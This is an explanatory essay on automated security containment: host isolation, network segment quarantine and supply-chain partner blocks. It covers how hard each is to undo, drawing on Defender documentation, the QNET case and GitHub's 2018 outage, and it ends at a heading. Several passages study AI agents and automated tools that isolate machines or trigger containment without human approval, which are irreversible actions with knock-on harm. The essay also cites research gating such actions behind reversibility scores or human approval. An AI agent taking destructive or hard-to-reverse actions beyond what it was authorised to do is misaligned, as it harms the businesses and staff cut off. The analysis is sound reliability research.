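# Irreversible autonomous actions in security response: isolating hosts, quarantining network segments and blocking supply-chain partners

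## What automated containment is, and what it means to undo it

Containment stops an attack from spreading before anyone has removed its cause. A security team, or the software it runs, cuts off a computer, an account, a part of the network or an outside firm. The attacker can no longer use what has been cut off, but neither can anyone else who needs it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines containment as preventing the expansion of an incident and adds that most incidents need some form of it. In automated containment, software contains the incident without waiting for a person.

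### From alert to action

Large organisations usually have a security operations centre, a team that watches their networks by working through a shared stream of alerts. Programs called detectors compare activity on computers and networks with signs of attack and raise an alert when they find a match. Many alerts come from EDR (endpoint detection and response), software on computers that records activity, detects attacks and carries out commands such as isolation. An analyst then investigates whose machine it is, what ran on it, where it connected and whether there is an innocent explanation. If the attack looks real, the team acts, and later removes the cause and brings systems back into service.

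*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), which describes one partly automated system, estimates that a standard centre receives ten thousand to a hundred thousand alerts a day. Most are false positives, harmless activity that a detector flags as an attack. No team of people can look closely at each alert. NIST asks organisations to consider letting security tools perform some containment automatically, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. It also recommends that people remain able to choose and carry out containment by hand, instead of or alongside the automation.

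Organisations usually automate their response with a playbook, which is a fixed script of steps. For example, if the EDR software reports ransomware on a laptop, a simple playbook might call for isolating the laptop, opening a ticket and phoning its owner. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a 2023 industry standard from OASIS, defines a common format so that organisations can share playbooks, but warns that most will need changes before they work on another organisation's network.

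### Rules, classifiers and agents

A fixed rule runs the script when a condition that a person wrote in advance is met. Elastic's *Isolate a host*, the documentation of a commercial EDR product, describes how an administrator attaches isolation to a detection rule so that the software isolates a computer whenever the rule's conditions hold. Elastic warns on the same page that this can disrupt legitimate users or block critical business processes. Anyone can read a rule and predict what it will do, but the rule doesn't account for anything its author left out. *AgentSOC* (2026), a proposal for AI-assisted operations, faults static playbooks for failing to distinguish high-impact interventions from low-impact ones.

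A trained classifier replaces the written condition with a statistical model that learns from past examples of harmless and hostile activity to score new activity. People still choose the score that triggers an action. They judge such a model partly by its precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. Vallabhaneni and colleagues trained a similar system, a policy that learned through rewards which evidence to fetch next and when to give a verdict. It reached a precision of 0.91 and found 87 per cent of the staged attacks in eight days of unseen login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Roughly one in eleven of its positive verdicts was therefore wrong. The test covered only one network and one set of attackers.

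An AI agent uses a language model to investigate alerts and can call tools that change the network. It chooses its own questions, reads log entries as text, and may propose a response that no rule mentions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes an agent in a security operations centre that summarises the root cause, proposes containment and, if someone has connected it to the response system, triggers the containment directly. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced guidance on agents, written with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agencies describe an agent as a language model working with external tools, data sources, memory and planning.

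This flexibility also means that nobody can tell in advance what an agent will do. Vallabhaneni and colleagues object that a large network doesn't fit into the text a language model can process at once, so the model may guess whether isolating a given machine will shut the attacker out or just move the attack to another machine. In their own design, a fixed threshold of 25 logins from one machine within ten seconds raises the alert, the trained policy reaches the verdict, and one language model writes an explanation while another checks the evidence. A person then approves any change. The median time from trigger to finished recommendation was 6.3 seconds, of which the policy took 0.04 and the writing 3.8.

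Whichever of these decides, the command that reaches the network is the same, and so are its effects.

### The three actions

Host isolation cuts one computer off from almost all network traffic, usually through software running on it. The computer stays on and normally keeps a link to the security system, so analysts can examine it and later release it by lifting the isolation.

Segment quarantine blocks traffic into and out of a whole part of a network. It is useful when responders know roughly where the attacker is but have not yet identified the compromised machines.

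A partner block cuts off a supplier or customer, for example by revoking its tokens (digital keys), closing its network link, or blocking its mail or software packages. The partner loses a service too, and may set its own terms for reconnecting.

CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced COUN7ER, a database of individual countermeasures for use after a break-in. Its entry on host isolation, CM0065, is *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025). An endpoint here is any device at which network communication ends, from a smartphone to a server. According to the entry, isolation blocks an adversary's initial access, movement between machines, and command and control, the channel through which an attacker steers malware from outside. However, malware that needs no live instructions can keep working inside the isolated machine.

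CISA warns, "Isolating critical endpoints may disrupt important business operations." Responders should weigh this risk before they act, so the steps have them identify the compromised machine and find out its purpose, type and owner before isolating it. CISA also allows automatic isolation when circumstances warrant immediate containment. Software that isolates a machine within seconds can follow the same order only if someone has already recorded those details. The CISA entry assumes effective asset management, meaning an accurate inventory of machines and their purposes. It also advises keeping backups or spare devices ready.

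### Restoring a setting and restoring its effects

Host isolation, network segment quarantines and blocks on supply-chain partners can all be turned off. In Elastic's product, one command releases an isolated host. The "Isolated" label then disappears, and the user receives a message that the computer is back on the network. In the OASIS standard, mitigation playbooks quarantine users or devices until a proper repair is possible, and responders then reverse the quarantine.

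Releasing an isolated machine reverses a setting and lets traffic flow again. It doesn't undo what happened during the isolation, when orders went unanswered, scheduled jobs failed, and other machines kept changing data that the isolated machine also held.

Turning off a containment measure does not necessarily restore the earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which classifies what AI agents do through their tools, sets conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever took the action must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. In the meantime, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Blocking a supply-chain partner fails the last condition as soon as the partner notices the block and makes other arrangements.

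Undoing an action from a perfect record can still destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, let a later writer change a different paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit in several ways. Putting back the saved copy restored the original exactly but erased the later work in all four versions of the file. A merge that compared the changes removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's, but it left the file unchanged where both had edited the same line. The test used synthetic files and didn't involve isolating a machine, so the result applies to containment only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because a business that keeps working while one of its servers is cut off is like the later writer, and restoring a snapshot of that server can erase what the business has done since.

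### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

An action is reversible if responders can restore the setting they changed and undo the effects, with little effort or expense and within a known time. Holding a suspicious email for ten minutes and then delivering it is an example. An action is compensable if responders can restore the setting but can make up for the effects only through further work or payment. For example, if they lock a payroll clerk's account on the afternoon when wages are due, they can unlock it in seconds, but the late wages will require a second payment run and perhaps refunds of employees' bank charges. An action is irreversible if responders can neither undo its effects nor make up for them, such as wiping a laptop that held the only copy of a file.

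The scheme is older than AI agents. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, trace it to the saga pattern, a 1987 idea from database theory in which long transactions carry compensating steps in case a later part fails. In their notation an action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id,

which means that performing the action and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. A compensable action has no such inverse, only a further action comp(*a*) that leads to an acceptable state at a cost above zero. It follows that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, no amount of clever planning avoids the cost, and after an irreversible one full repair is impossible. The proof takes a few lines because the result is already in the definitions. All the difficulty lies in putting an action into the right class.

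Governments now explicitly ask for reversibility. In joint guidance quoted by the company TinyFish, the six agencies advise organisations to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". But specialists disagree about which actions are reversible. Vallabhaneni and colleagues classify disconnecting a host or closing a segment as irreversible and require human approval for both, but they also require their system to attach a rollback script to every action it proposes. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access, credentials and availability in a separate class, "hard to recover". They drafted labels for 536 agent tools with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI help, his ratings matched the draft in only 75 cases and were stricter in 67. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who might have observed the change and who could carry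 out the recovery.

Some of this is untidy labelling. Mostly, I think a reader should conclude, the command alone does not settle the class.

The target matters as much. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text, then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in the Safari version they tested, and text in a rich editor came back in none of the three. In a security operations centre, locking the account of an employee on holiday disrupts nothing, but locking the account that runs the nightly backups leaves the firm without a backup for that night.

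An action's class can change the longer it stays in place. If the lock is lifted after a minute, the payroll clerk tries again and gets in, and the action was reversible. If it lasts a day, the wages are late and the lock is compensable. If the clerk had to submit a bid that day before a closing date, the lock is irreversible, because the organization can't extend someone else's deadline. NIST lists duration among the factors in choosing a containment measure, and its examples are an emergency workaround removed within hours, a temporary one lasting up to two weeks, and a permanent solution.

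Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn this sliding quality into a score between 0 and 1. People first write down, for each tool, what would undo it and how confident they are in that, a weight *w*. The score φ then depends on the kind of undoing available:

| Way back | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse exists | φ = *w* |
| An inverse exists only while some condition holds | φ = *w* while it holds, otherwise 0 |
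| A further action compensates at a loss | φ = *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up or has an outside side effect | φ = 0 |

A sequence of steps gets the score of its weakest step, and in Kang and colleagues' tests the system refused any action that scored below 0.80. With invented numbers, a lock with *w* = 0.95 and no loss passes, but if the late wages count as a loss of 0.3, the score falls to about 0.67 and the system refuses. The tests simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms firms, and the check improved results in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain. The scoring is useful here as a way to write down conditions and losses, but it has no track record in security work. It also measures only how far an action can be undone. A compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, as Waghmare and Sufi point out,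 so severity needs a separate assessment.

### A food distributor

An invented distributor buys chilled food, stores it in one warehouse and sells it to shops. An order clerk works on an office laptop. The warehouse has its own network segment, which contains the stock database. A haulage company collects the goods and exchanges data with the distributor through an API, a programmed link between two firms' systems.

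| Part of the business | What it depends on | Who depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | The stock database, for what is available to sell | The order clerk, and the shops that place orders through the clerk |
| Warehouse segment with the stock database | Orders from the office and collection times from the haulier | Warehouse staff, whose scanners look up each pallet in the database; the order clerk; the API, which draws its load lists from the database |
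| Haulage partner, connected through the API | Load lists from the distributor | The distributor, for transport; the shops, for deliveries; the haulier's other customers, who share its lorries |

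## Cutting one computer off the network

The order clerk's laptop is the smallest part of the food distributor's business that a security team could cut off. Host isolation cuts it off using software already running on the laptop, so nobody has to unplug a cable or reconfigure a router. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial EDR product, is a useful example because Microsoft documents the isolation command, its automatic form and several ways that releasing a computer can fail.

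### From verdict to release

Isolation starts when an analyst reading the alerts, or a Defender feature called automatic attack disruption, identifies a computer as compromised. According to Microsoft, the feature combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and acts on them. It uses decision trees, neural networks, graph models and purpose-built small language models, so it is closer to a trained classifier than to an AI agent. Microsoft says the detectors that trigger its containment actions have a precision of 99 per cent or higher.

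An analyst then orders the isolation by pressing a button and typing a comment, or another program sends the same order to Microsoft's cloud service. In Microsoft's published specification, the order identifies the computer, gives a reason and specifies full isolation, selective isolation or a variant for computers that don't run Defender. It has no field for how long the isolation should last. The service's reply confirms only that it has created the action, so the analyst has to check a separate log to see whether the isolation succeeded.

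The laptop then receives the order when it next checks in with the Defender service. Red Canary, a security company that supports Defender customers, explains that the Defender software on a computer always opens the connection itself, so the service can't push a change to it.

Once the order arrives, the laptop blocks its own traffic. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, only certain programs and destinations stay connected. On Linux, Defender relies on iptables, the system's packet filter. Adding or changing an iptables rule on the isolated machine lifts the isolation, so an administrator can end it by accident. Isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting several virtual computers on one physical machine, also cuts off every virtual computer on it, so a command aimed at one machine may disconnect a dozen.

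While the laptop is isolated, analysts can use its link to Defender to collect evidence such as running processes, open network connections, scheduled tasks and security logs, some of which would be lost if they switched the machine off. With selective isolation, the clerk may keep Outlook and Teams, though only the classic versions, so the security team can explain what is happening. Windows displays a notice that the machine is isolated, but Defender shows none on other systems. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an article on an independent blog, points out that a Mac or Linux user will see only a broken network and may call a help desk that doesn't know the cause.

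An analyst releases the laptop by pressing another button. The laptop receives that command at its next check-in, usually within a few minutes, and removes its own block.

### Isolation in 128 seconds

In 2026 Microsoft published an account of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. Defender isolated the affected computer without anyone's approval.

| Time | Event | Seconds since first detection |
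|---|---|---|
| 08:30 to 09:22 | A user opens a malicious file. It starts mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program, which fetches more malicious code from the attacker's server. | |
| 09:23:20 | The fetched code runs. Two separate Defender detectors raise alerts within the same second. | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender has linked the alerts and selects isolation. | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | Defender issues the isolation command. | 116 |
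| 09:25:28 | The computer can reach only Defender's own services. | 128 |

Linking the alerts and selecting a response took 102 of the 128 seconds, and the command took effect 26 seconds later. A faster network command would have saved at most 26 seconds. If a person had read the alerts instead and needed ten minutes, the whole process would have taken almost five times as long.

Timing started at the first alert, when the attacker was already on the machine. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker could have had up to 53 minutes on the machine before the first alert. But Microsoft's list of attack techniques puts the same event at about 09:23:20, so it is unclear how long the attacker was there before the alert.

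Microsoft also says that Defender cut the attack off before the second-stage code could establish persistence, meaning a way to survive a restart. But that code had already run, and the detectors had picked up Windows registry changes that looked like preparation for persistence. Isolation could stop the code from receiving instructions or downloading more, but not from running. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity afterwards.

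QNET is a single case, chosen by Microsoft, from a system that disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month according to the company's *defender news*. The attacker hadn't tried to reach other machines before the isolation, so nobody can know how far the attack would have spread before a person responded. Microsoft doesn't report when the computer was reconnected or what its user lost in the meantime. I think the case is good evidence that automatic isolation can work in about two minutes, but it can't show how often the feature isolates the wrong machine or how much disruption that causes.

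Microsoft limits automatic isolation more tightly than manual isolation. Automatic isolation covers only workstations that run Defender, not servers. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, it also ends by itself after a set period, and a security operator can release the machine sooner. With manual isolation, a person releases the machine once it is safe, according to instructions from Attic Security, another vendor.

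The time limit protects the clerk whose harmless laptop Defender has isolated overnight with nobody on duty. But if the laptop is infected and nobody has cleaned it before the time limit expires, the attacker gets the connection back. Microsoft's overview doesn't give the length of the time limit, so a customer can't weigh these two risks from the overview alone.

The feature appears to still be in preview, which means customers can use it but Microsoft may change it substantially. Microsoft listed it as a preview in May 2026. In its news for June and July and its announcements for the Ignite conference in November, Microsoft reported that other Defender features had become generally available but didn't mention this one.

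### Blocking the neighbours, the account or a few ports

Isolation needs working security software on the compromised computer, and it can cut off too much when everyone else depends on that machine. Defender therefore has other containment actions that block traffic somewhere other than on the compromised computer.

| Action | Where the block applies | What stays open | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
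| Isolate device | On the compromised computer | The link to Defender, and any agreed exceptions | By itself if automatic, otherwise when a person releases it |
| Contain device | On other computers that run Defender | Traffic to the internet and to machines without Defender | When a person releases it |
| Contain user | On every supported computer that runs Defender | The account itself, and services that don't depend on those computers | Within five days, or when a person undoes it |
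| Disable user | In the directory that checks logons | The computer, and any malware on it | When a person restores the account |
| Contain a critical server | At selected ports, in selected directions | The server's essential functions | When a person undoes it |

Containing a device is useful for a machine without Defender, such as a contractor's laptop plugged into the distributor's office network. The Windows computers that run Defender block all traffic to and from the laptop, though Microsoft says its details can take up to five minutes to reach them. They identify the laptop by its IP address (its number on the network) and keep blocking it if the address changes. If another device uses the same address, Defender warns the analyst, who might otherwise block the wrong machine. Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 devices at once, because longer lists can slow the computers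 doing the blocking.

The contractor's laptop can still reach the attacker over the internet, because the Defender machines around it control only their own traffic. Trackr.live notes that containing the laptop would achieve almost nothing in a café with no Defender machines nearby. But where there are such machines, they can block the laptop even if it is offline or doesn't respond to commands.

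An attacker with a stolen password may not need any particular computer. In one case described by Microsoft, attackers used a stolen account to try to encrypt other machines' files over the network, about half an hour after their activity began. They worked from a device that didn't run Defender, so Defender couldn't have isolated it directly. But Defender had already contained the account, and the machines that ran Defender blocked the attempt. The attackers came back later that day with other stolen accounts, which Defender also contained.

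Containing an account leaves it active in the directory, the central list of users and passwords. Protected computers reject only the kinds of connection from it that attackers use to move between machines, such as remote logons and file sharing. Disabling the account suspends it in the directory itself, which also locks both the attacker and the employee out of the mailbox.

Even the milder action can destroy work immediately. Containment by attack disruption ends the user's Remote Desktop sessions, in which someone controls a distant computer, and closes every program running in them, so an unsaved report is lost. Isolating a laptop, by contrast, leaves its local programs running. Defender applies a newer variant of containment to accounts it predicts an attacker will use next. This variant avoids the loss by blocking new sessions and leaving existing ones open.

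Microsoft requires the Global Administrator role to undo the containment of a user, and it advises organisations to keep that role for emergencies. If the containment has reached a domain controller, a server that checks logons for the whole network, it also changes a central policy, and the organisation's domain controllers copy that change to one another. Undoing the containment restores the old policy, which the domain controllers then have to copy again.

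Account containment can't replace isolation when hostile code is already running on the machine, as it was at QNET. Microsoft argues that the attacker can then communicate and operate without relying on the user's identity. It recommends using both measures, because an attacker cut off from the computer may still have the password.

Domain controllers need separate treatment, as do DNS servers, which turn names into network addresses, and DHCP servers, which assign those addresses. If a security team isolated the distributor's only domain controller, the clerk and the warehouse staff might be unable to log on, even though their own computers had not been isolated. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, explains that fully isolating such servers could disrupt the business. Defender instead identifies the server's role and applies a matching policy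 that blocks selected ports, the numbered channels for different kinds of traffic, in selected directions.

Partial isolation keeps people working while closing the routes the attacker is using. But it leaves a compromised server connected, so an attacker who finds a way through one of the remaining open ports can continue. For a domain controller, partial isolation is probably still the better choice, provided someone investigates quickly. For a clerk's laptop, which only one person needs, full isolation is simpler and safer.

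### When the release never arrives

The release order has to reach the laptop through the connection that isolation leaves open. If isolation closes that connection too, the laptop can't receive the order and stays isolated.

A VPN can prevent an isolated computer from being released. It is an encrypted tunnel between a remote computer and the company network, and a full tunnel carries all the computer's traffic, including Defender's. Microsoft warns that a computer behind a full tunnel can't reach the Defender service after isolation. The computer therefore never receives an analyst's command to release it. Microsoft recommends a split tunnel, in which Defender's traffic goes directly to the internet. For a computer that is already stuck, Red Canary has the user disconnect the VPN and then tries a restart.

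A web proxy can also prevent a computer from being released from isolation. A proxy is a server that passes on a company's web traffic, and on some networks Defender can reach its service only that way. Microsoft says that such computers might not recover from full isolation and recommends selective isolation for them. A company should test the release on a spare laptop first, because the order to isolate works in either set-up and only the release may fail.

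Microsoft states that Defender keeps trying to isolate an offline computer for up to three days. If the computer hasn't reconnected by then, an administrator has to issue the order again. Suppose an alert arrives on Friday evening, just after the clerk has closed the laptop and left for a week's holiday. When the laptop reconnects the following week, any malware is still on it and no isolation order is pending. If the clerk reconnects it on Sunday instead, Defender isolates it on the basis of an alert two days old.

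Microsoft gives the three-day period only for isolation, not for release. Red Canary's *Contain Threats with Network Isolation* says that its service queues isolation and release requests for offline machines and carries them out when the machines reconnect. Normal traffic resumes only after a successful check-in, so a release that an analyst ordered on Monday may not have taken effect by Thursday. Checking the machine's state is therefore a better way to find out whether the clerk can work than checking the request.

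The last resort is a script that removes the isolation. An administrator downloads it from the Defender console, copies it to the stuck computer and runs it with administrator rights. Microsoft limits each script to one device and three days, presumably so that an attacker can't collect scripts and free machines at will. The script works only on Windows versions with certain updates.

This might take a technician ten minutes with a USB stick for the clerk in the office, but for an employee working from home it may require a courier, or giving administrator rights over the phone to someone who shouldn't have them. If the computer lacks the necessary updates, the technician will probably have to reimage it, according to trackr.live, which means wiping it and installing everything again. Simpler remedies may well work first. If they don't, the employee loses every file stored only on that laptop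 because of a block that one command should have lifted.

An expiry time should help in these cases, but only if the laptop itself tracks the time. If the Defender service tracks it and sends a release command at the end, a laptop that can't reach the service will stay isolated. Microsoft's overview doesn't specify which one tracks the time. A customer can find out by isolating a test machine with an expiry time, blocking its connection to Defender and checking whether the isolation ends on time.

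Well before automatic isolation, security software sometimes disabled what was needed to repair its own mistakes. One well-known case involved antivirus quarantine, in which the software moves or locks a suspect file so that nothing can run it. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released update 5958, which caused its antivirus software to mistake svchost.exe for a virus on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Windows uses that file to run many of its basic services, including some that networking depends on. Computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. McAfee issued a corrected update, but computers without a network connection couldn't download it, so technicians had to go from machine to machine. McAfee estimated that the fault had affected less than half of one per cent of its business customers, but the University of Michigan's medical school reported that 8,000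 of its 25,000 computers had crashed.

Sophos made a similar mistake on 19 September 2012. A faulty detection called Shh/Updater-B flagged software updaters, including Sophos's own. The company corrected the detection, but computers were supposed to receive the correction through the Sophos updater. Where the antivirus software had blocked or removed that updater, administrators had to repair it before they could deliver the fix.

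In both incidents, as with host isolation, reversing the action depended on something the action could disable. In 2010 the repair needed the network, in 2012 it needed the updater, and a release from Defender needs the connection to Defender's service. Neither company meant to isolate anything, and quarantining a file is different from isolating a host, but the dependency is the same. A security team can check for it in advance by listing what the release needs and making sure the containment action doesn't touch it.

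### What a clean release leaves behind

Suppose none of this goes wrong. Defender isolates the distributor's laptop at 10:50 because of a false positive, an analyst spots the mistake, and the laptop is back on the network at 11:30 with its original settings.

At 10:50 the clerk was halfway through a long order in a web form. The session with the stock database expired while the laptop was isolated, and when the clerk logs in again, the form is empty. A restart, which Red Canary suggests for a laptop that won't come out of isolation, would also have closed every unsaved document. The clerk can retype the order from notes, if there are any. If a shop dictated it over the phone, someone has to call the shop again.

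The laptop was also due to send the morning's orders to the warehouse at 11:00. The job started but failed because the laptop had no network connection. Lifting the isolation doesn't restart it. Some schedulers retry a failed job, while others wait until the next scheduled time, in this case tomorrow morning. In that case, unless somebody notices, the warehouse packs nothing for those shops, and the haulier's lorry leaves at noon without their goods.

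The clerk had just sent one order when the computer was isolated, and never received a confirmation. Either the database recorded the order and the reply was lost, or the order never arrived. Sending it again could give the shop two deliveries of chilled food, and not sending it could leave the shop with none, so the clerk has to ask the warehouse to look it up.

Isolation may also leave conflicting copies of a file. If the clerk kept editing a shared price list during those forty minutes while a colleague edited the online version, the laptop and the server now hold different versions, and someone who knows the prices must decide which changes to keep.

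Most of this can be made up for with an hour of retyping and phone calls, perhaps an extra delivery run, and an apology to the shops. The security system's log will show an isolation at 10:50 and a successful release at 11:30, but nothing about the order form, the failed job or the lorry, so the security team has to ask the clerk what harm a false positive did.

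## Quarantining a network segment

Suppose detectors at the food distributor show an intruder reading the stock database, but nobody can tell which warehouse machine the intruder is using. Isolating machines one at a time would give the intruder time to move. The security team can instead close the whole warehouse segment at its border. That takes one change and needs no security software on the machines inside, so it also works for label printers and old servers that can't run any. But it also cuts off every healthy machine in the segment from the people outside who need it.

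Traffic between machines inside the segment usually doesn't cross its border. After the quarantine, the intruder can't reach the office or the internet, but may still be able to move from one warehouse machine to the next.

### Four ways to close a segment

Quarantining a segment usually means adding a rule to a firewall, a device that allows or blocks traffic. Most firewalls are stateful, meaning they keep a list of the connections they have allowed and pass later traffic on those connections without a full check. An access list is a simpler set of rules on a router or switch, which checks every packet (the small unit in which networks carry data) without tracking connections.

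An administrator can also move the warehouse machines to an empty virtual network. Switches can divide one set of cables into several separate networks, so the move requires no rewiring. In a cloud, where the servers are virtual too, administrators usually use a security group, a list of permitted traffic that applies to every server in the group.

These methods differ in how they treat connections that are already open, including the intruder's. In *Security Group allowing traffic to VM doesn't seem to be reset*, a support article from the Linux company SUSE, an administrator permits test messages to a server, gets replies, withdraws the permission and still gets replies. SUSE calls this expected behaviour, because the Linux packet filter passes everything that belongs to an established connection.

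Amazon's cloud service, AWS, works in a similar way. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, changing a rule doesn't immediately interrupt the connections that the group is tracking. They stay open until they time out, by default after 350 seconds without traffic on the newest type of server and after five days on most others. A connection that carries a little traffic every few minutes never reaches either limit. AWS advises customers to keep useful connections open this way, and an intruder could do the same with a remote-control channel.

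The group doesn't track every connection. If its rules allow a type of traffic from any address and all replies to any address, AWS normally doesn't track those connections, and removing the rule cuts them immediately. In AWS's example, removing the rule that allowed an SSH (remote login) session ends the session at once if the rule was open to any address, but the session continues if the rule allowed only a single address. An intruder can therefore stay connected longer on a server with narrower rules.

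AWS recommends a network ACL, its form of access list, for interrupting all traffic immediately, because it breaks existing connections if it blocks traffic in either direction. AWS's *Security group rules* explains that when a server belongs to several security groups, their rules combine into one set. Adding an empty quarantine group therefore blocks nothing unless it replaces the old group. Security groups also don't block name lookups sent to Amazon's built-in service, and malware can hide stolen data in those lookups.

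Other providers handle existing connections differently. Open Telekom Cloud's *Does a Security Group Rule or a Firewall Rule Immediately Take Effect* states that any rule change clears connection tracking for every server in the group, so the new rules apply at once. A change to its firewall takes about 120 seconds to affect existing connections. The company therefore recommends security groups for an immediate cut, the opposite of AWS's advice. Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect* states that the system rechecks existing incoming connections but leaves existing outgoing ones alone. Malware usually connects outward from inside the network, so an outgoing connection is often the one a quarantine most needs to break.

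| Method | What happens to open connections |
|---|---|
| Firewall rule | On a stateful firewall they may continue until they time out or someone clears the list |
| Access list | They break at once |
| Change of virtual network | They lose their path at once, though programs at both ends may wait minutes before reporting an error |
| Cloud security group | On AWS, tracked connections continue; on Open Telekom Cloud all face the new rules at once; on Huawei Cloud outgoing ones continue |

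A playbook that works in one cloud can therefore leave the intruder connected in another, even though the console shows the new rule in force. A team can test for this by opening a connection to a test server, applying the quarantine and checking whether the connection drops. The team should also test lifting the quarantine, which can fail, as in host isolation, if the rule blocks the administrator's own connection. For this reason, some routers undo a change unless someone confirms it in time.

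### What fails first and what fails later

Name lookup and login fail first. If the distributor's DNS server is in the office, a warehouse scanner may be unable to find the stock database in the same building, even though the path between them is open. Some scanners will keep working for a few minutes using stored addresses. People already logged in can often continue, but a worker who starts a shift after the quarantine begins can't log in if the domain controller is on the other side.

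When a warehouse's network segment is quarantined, an order clerk's screen outside the segment freezes and the haulier's system gets no load lists. Firewalls often discard blocked traffic without sending a refusal, so programs wait for a reply instead of reporting an error. The waiting requests take up memory and connections, which can slow down even a system that needs the warehouse for only one of its tasks.

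Databases can start to diverge within seconds. Many companies keep several copies of a database. One copy, the primary, accepts changes (writes) and sends them to the others, the replicas. If the primary disappears, the remaining members of the cluster can vote to promote a replica. A cluster of *n* members usually requires a majority, which is

⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1

votes, or two out of three and three out of five. Two separate groups can't both have a majority, so at most one side of a broken network can elect a new primary. If a quarantine splits four members two and two, neither side can.

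The vote doesn't protect writes that the old primary accepted but hadn't yet passed on. It also doesn't stop the old primary from accepting more writes, unless someone has configured it to step down when it loses contact with the majority.

Suppose the distributor keeps a replica of the stock database in the office, and both copies show 100 cases of yoghurt when the quarantine begins. The office replica becomes a primary, and the clerk sells 80 cases from it. In the warehouse, staff load 30 cases onto a lorry and record them in the old primary. The office copy now shows 20 cases and the warehouse copy 70. Each copy is correct about its own transactions, but the distributor has committed 110 cases and had only 100. Reopening the segment lets the two copies exchange records, but someone still has to choose which shop goes without ten cases.

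Over the following hours, orders wait in queues and backups miss their slots. Some databases store every change on disk until the replica has received it, so a long quarantine can fill the disk and stop a primary that was working normally. When the segment reopens, the backlog arrives all at once, on top of ordinary traffic.

Credentials can also expire during a quarantine. Windows login tickets last ten hours by default, so a person who was still working in the afternoon may lose access by the evening. Servers identify themselves with digital certificates, which many renew automatically over the network. If a renewal falls due during the quarantine and fails, other machines may refuse to connect to that server after the quarantine ends, until an administrator issues a new certificate.

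### GitHub's 43 seconds

A short network interruption can do a lot of damage to databases. At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, technicians at GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, were replacing failing optical equipment. The work, which was maintenance and not a security action, cut the link between the company's network hub on the US East Coast and its main data centre on the same coast. The link was back after 43 seconds, but GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) reports that service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

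GitHub used a program called Orchestrator to manage its database clusters and replace failed primaries. Copies of Orchestrator ran in several places and made decisions by majority vote. During the break, the copies on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast could still reach one another. They had a majority, so they made databases on the West Coast the new primaries. When the link returned, GitHub's applications immediately began sending writes to them.

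The East Coast databases still held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, and the West Coast was now collecting writes that the East Coast didn't have. Neither side had a complete copy, so GitHub couldn't safely switch back. The number of stranded writes was small, with 954 in one of the busiest clusters.

Monitoring systems raised alerts two minutes after the break began, and engineers needed another eight to see that the clusters were in an unexpected state. By the time they were planning the repair, the West Coast clusters had stored nearly 40 minutes of users' work. The engineers decided to keep all of it and rebuild the East Coast copies to include it. Until they finished, applications on the East Coast had to send each write across the continent, and many couldn't work properly with the delay. The engineers knew this would make the site unusable for many people.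 They also paused webhooks, the automatic messages that notify other companies' systems of changes, and stopped building the websites that GitHub hosts for its users.

Rebuilding took most of the day. GitHub backed up its data every four hours but stored the backups remotely, and copying and loading several terabytes took hours. Engineers tested the restore procedure daily, but they had never had to rebuild a whole cluster from backup. The East Coast primaries were back at 11:12, more than twelve hours after the break. Dozens of replicas were still hours behind, so a user could see current data on one page and old data on the next. Then people in Europe and America started work, and the extra traffic made the replicas fall further behind until GitHub added more of them.

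The original arrangement was back in place at 16:24, but more than five million webhook events and 80,000 website builds were still waiting. The system discarded about 200,000 webhook messages that had exceeded the queue's time limit before engineers noticed and extended it. They finished clearing the backlog at 23:03.

The disruption lasted about two thousand times as long as the break. GitHub reports that no user data was lost in the end, although its engineers were still reconciling the stranded writes when the analysis appeared and expected to contact some users about theirs. The effects were compensable, but only with a day of disrupted service and a great deal of work.

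A security tool that quarantined the same data centre by mistake and released it after 43 seconds could have set off the same events, because Orchestrator reacted to the loss of contact, whatever its cause. A company with one database and no automatic failover would probably have seen 43 seconds of errors. A security team therefore cannot reliably estimate the harm from a quarantine's length unless it also knows which databases have copies on both sides of the boundary. Orchestrator had acted as configured, and GitHub afterwards planned to stop it from moving primaries between regions. A security team could similarly suspend automatic failover before quarantining a segment. The service would then stay down until the release, but only one side would accept writes.

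### The Irish health service switches everything off

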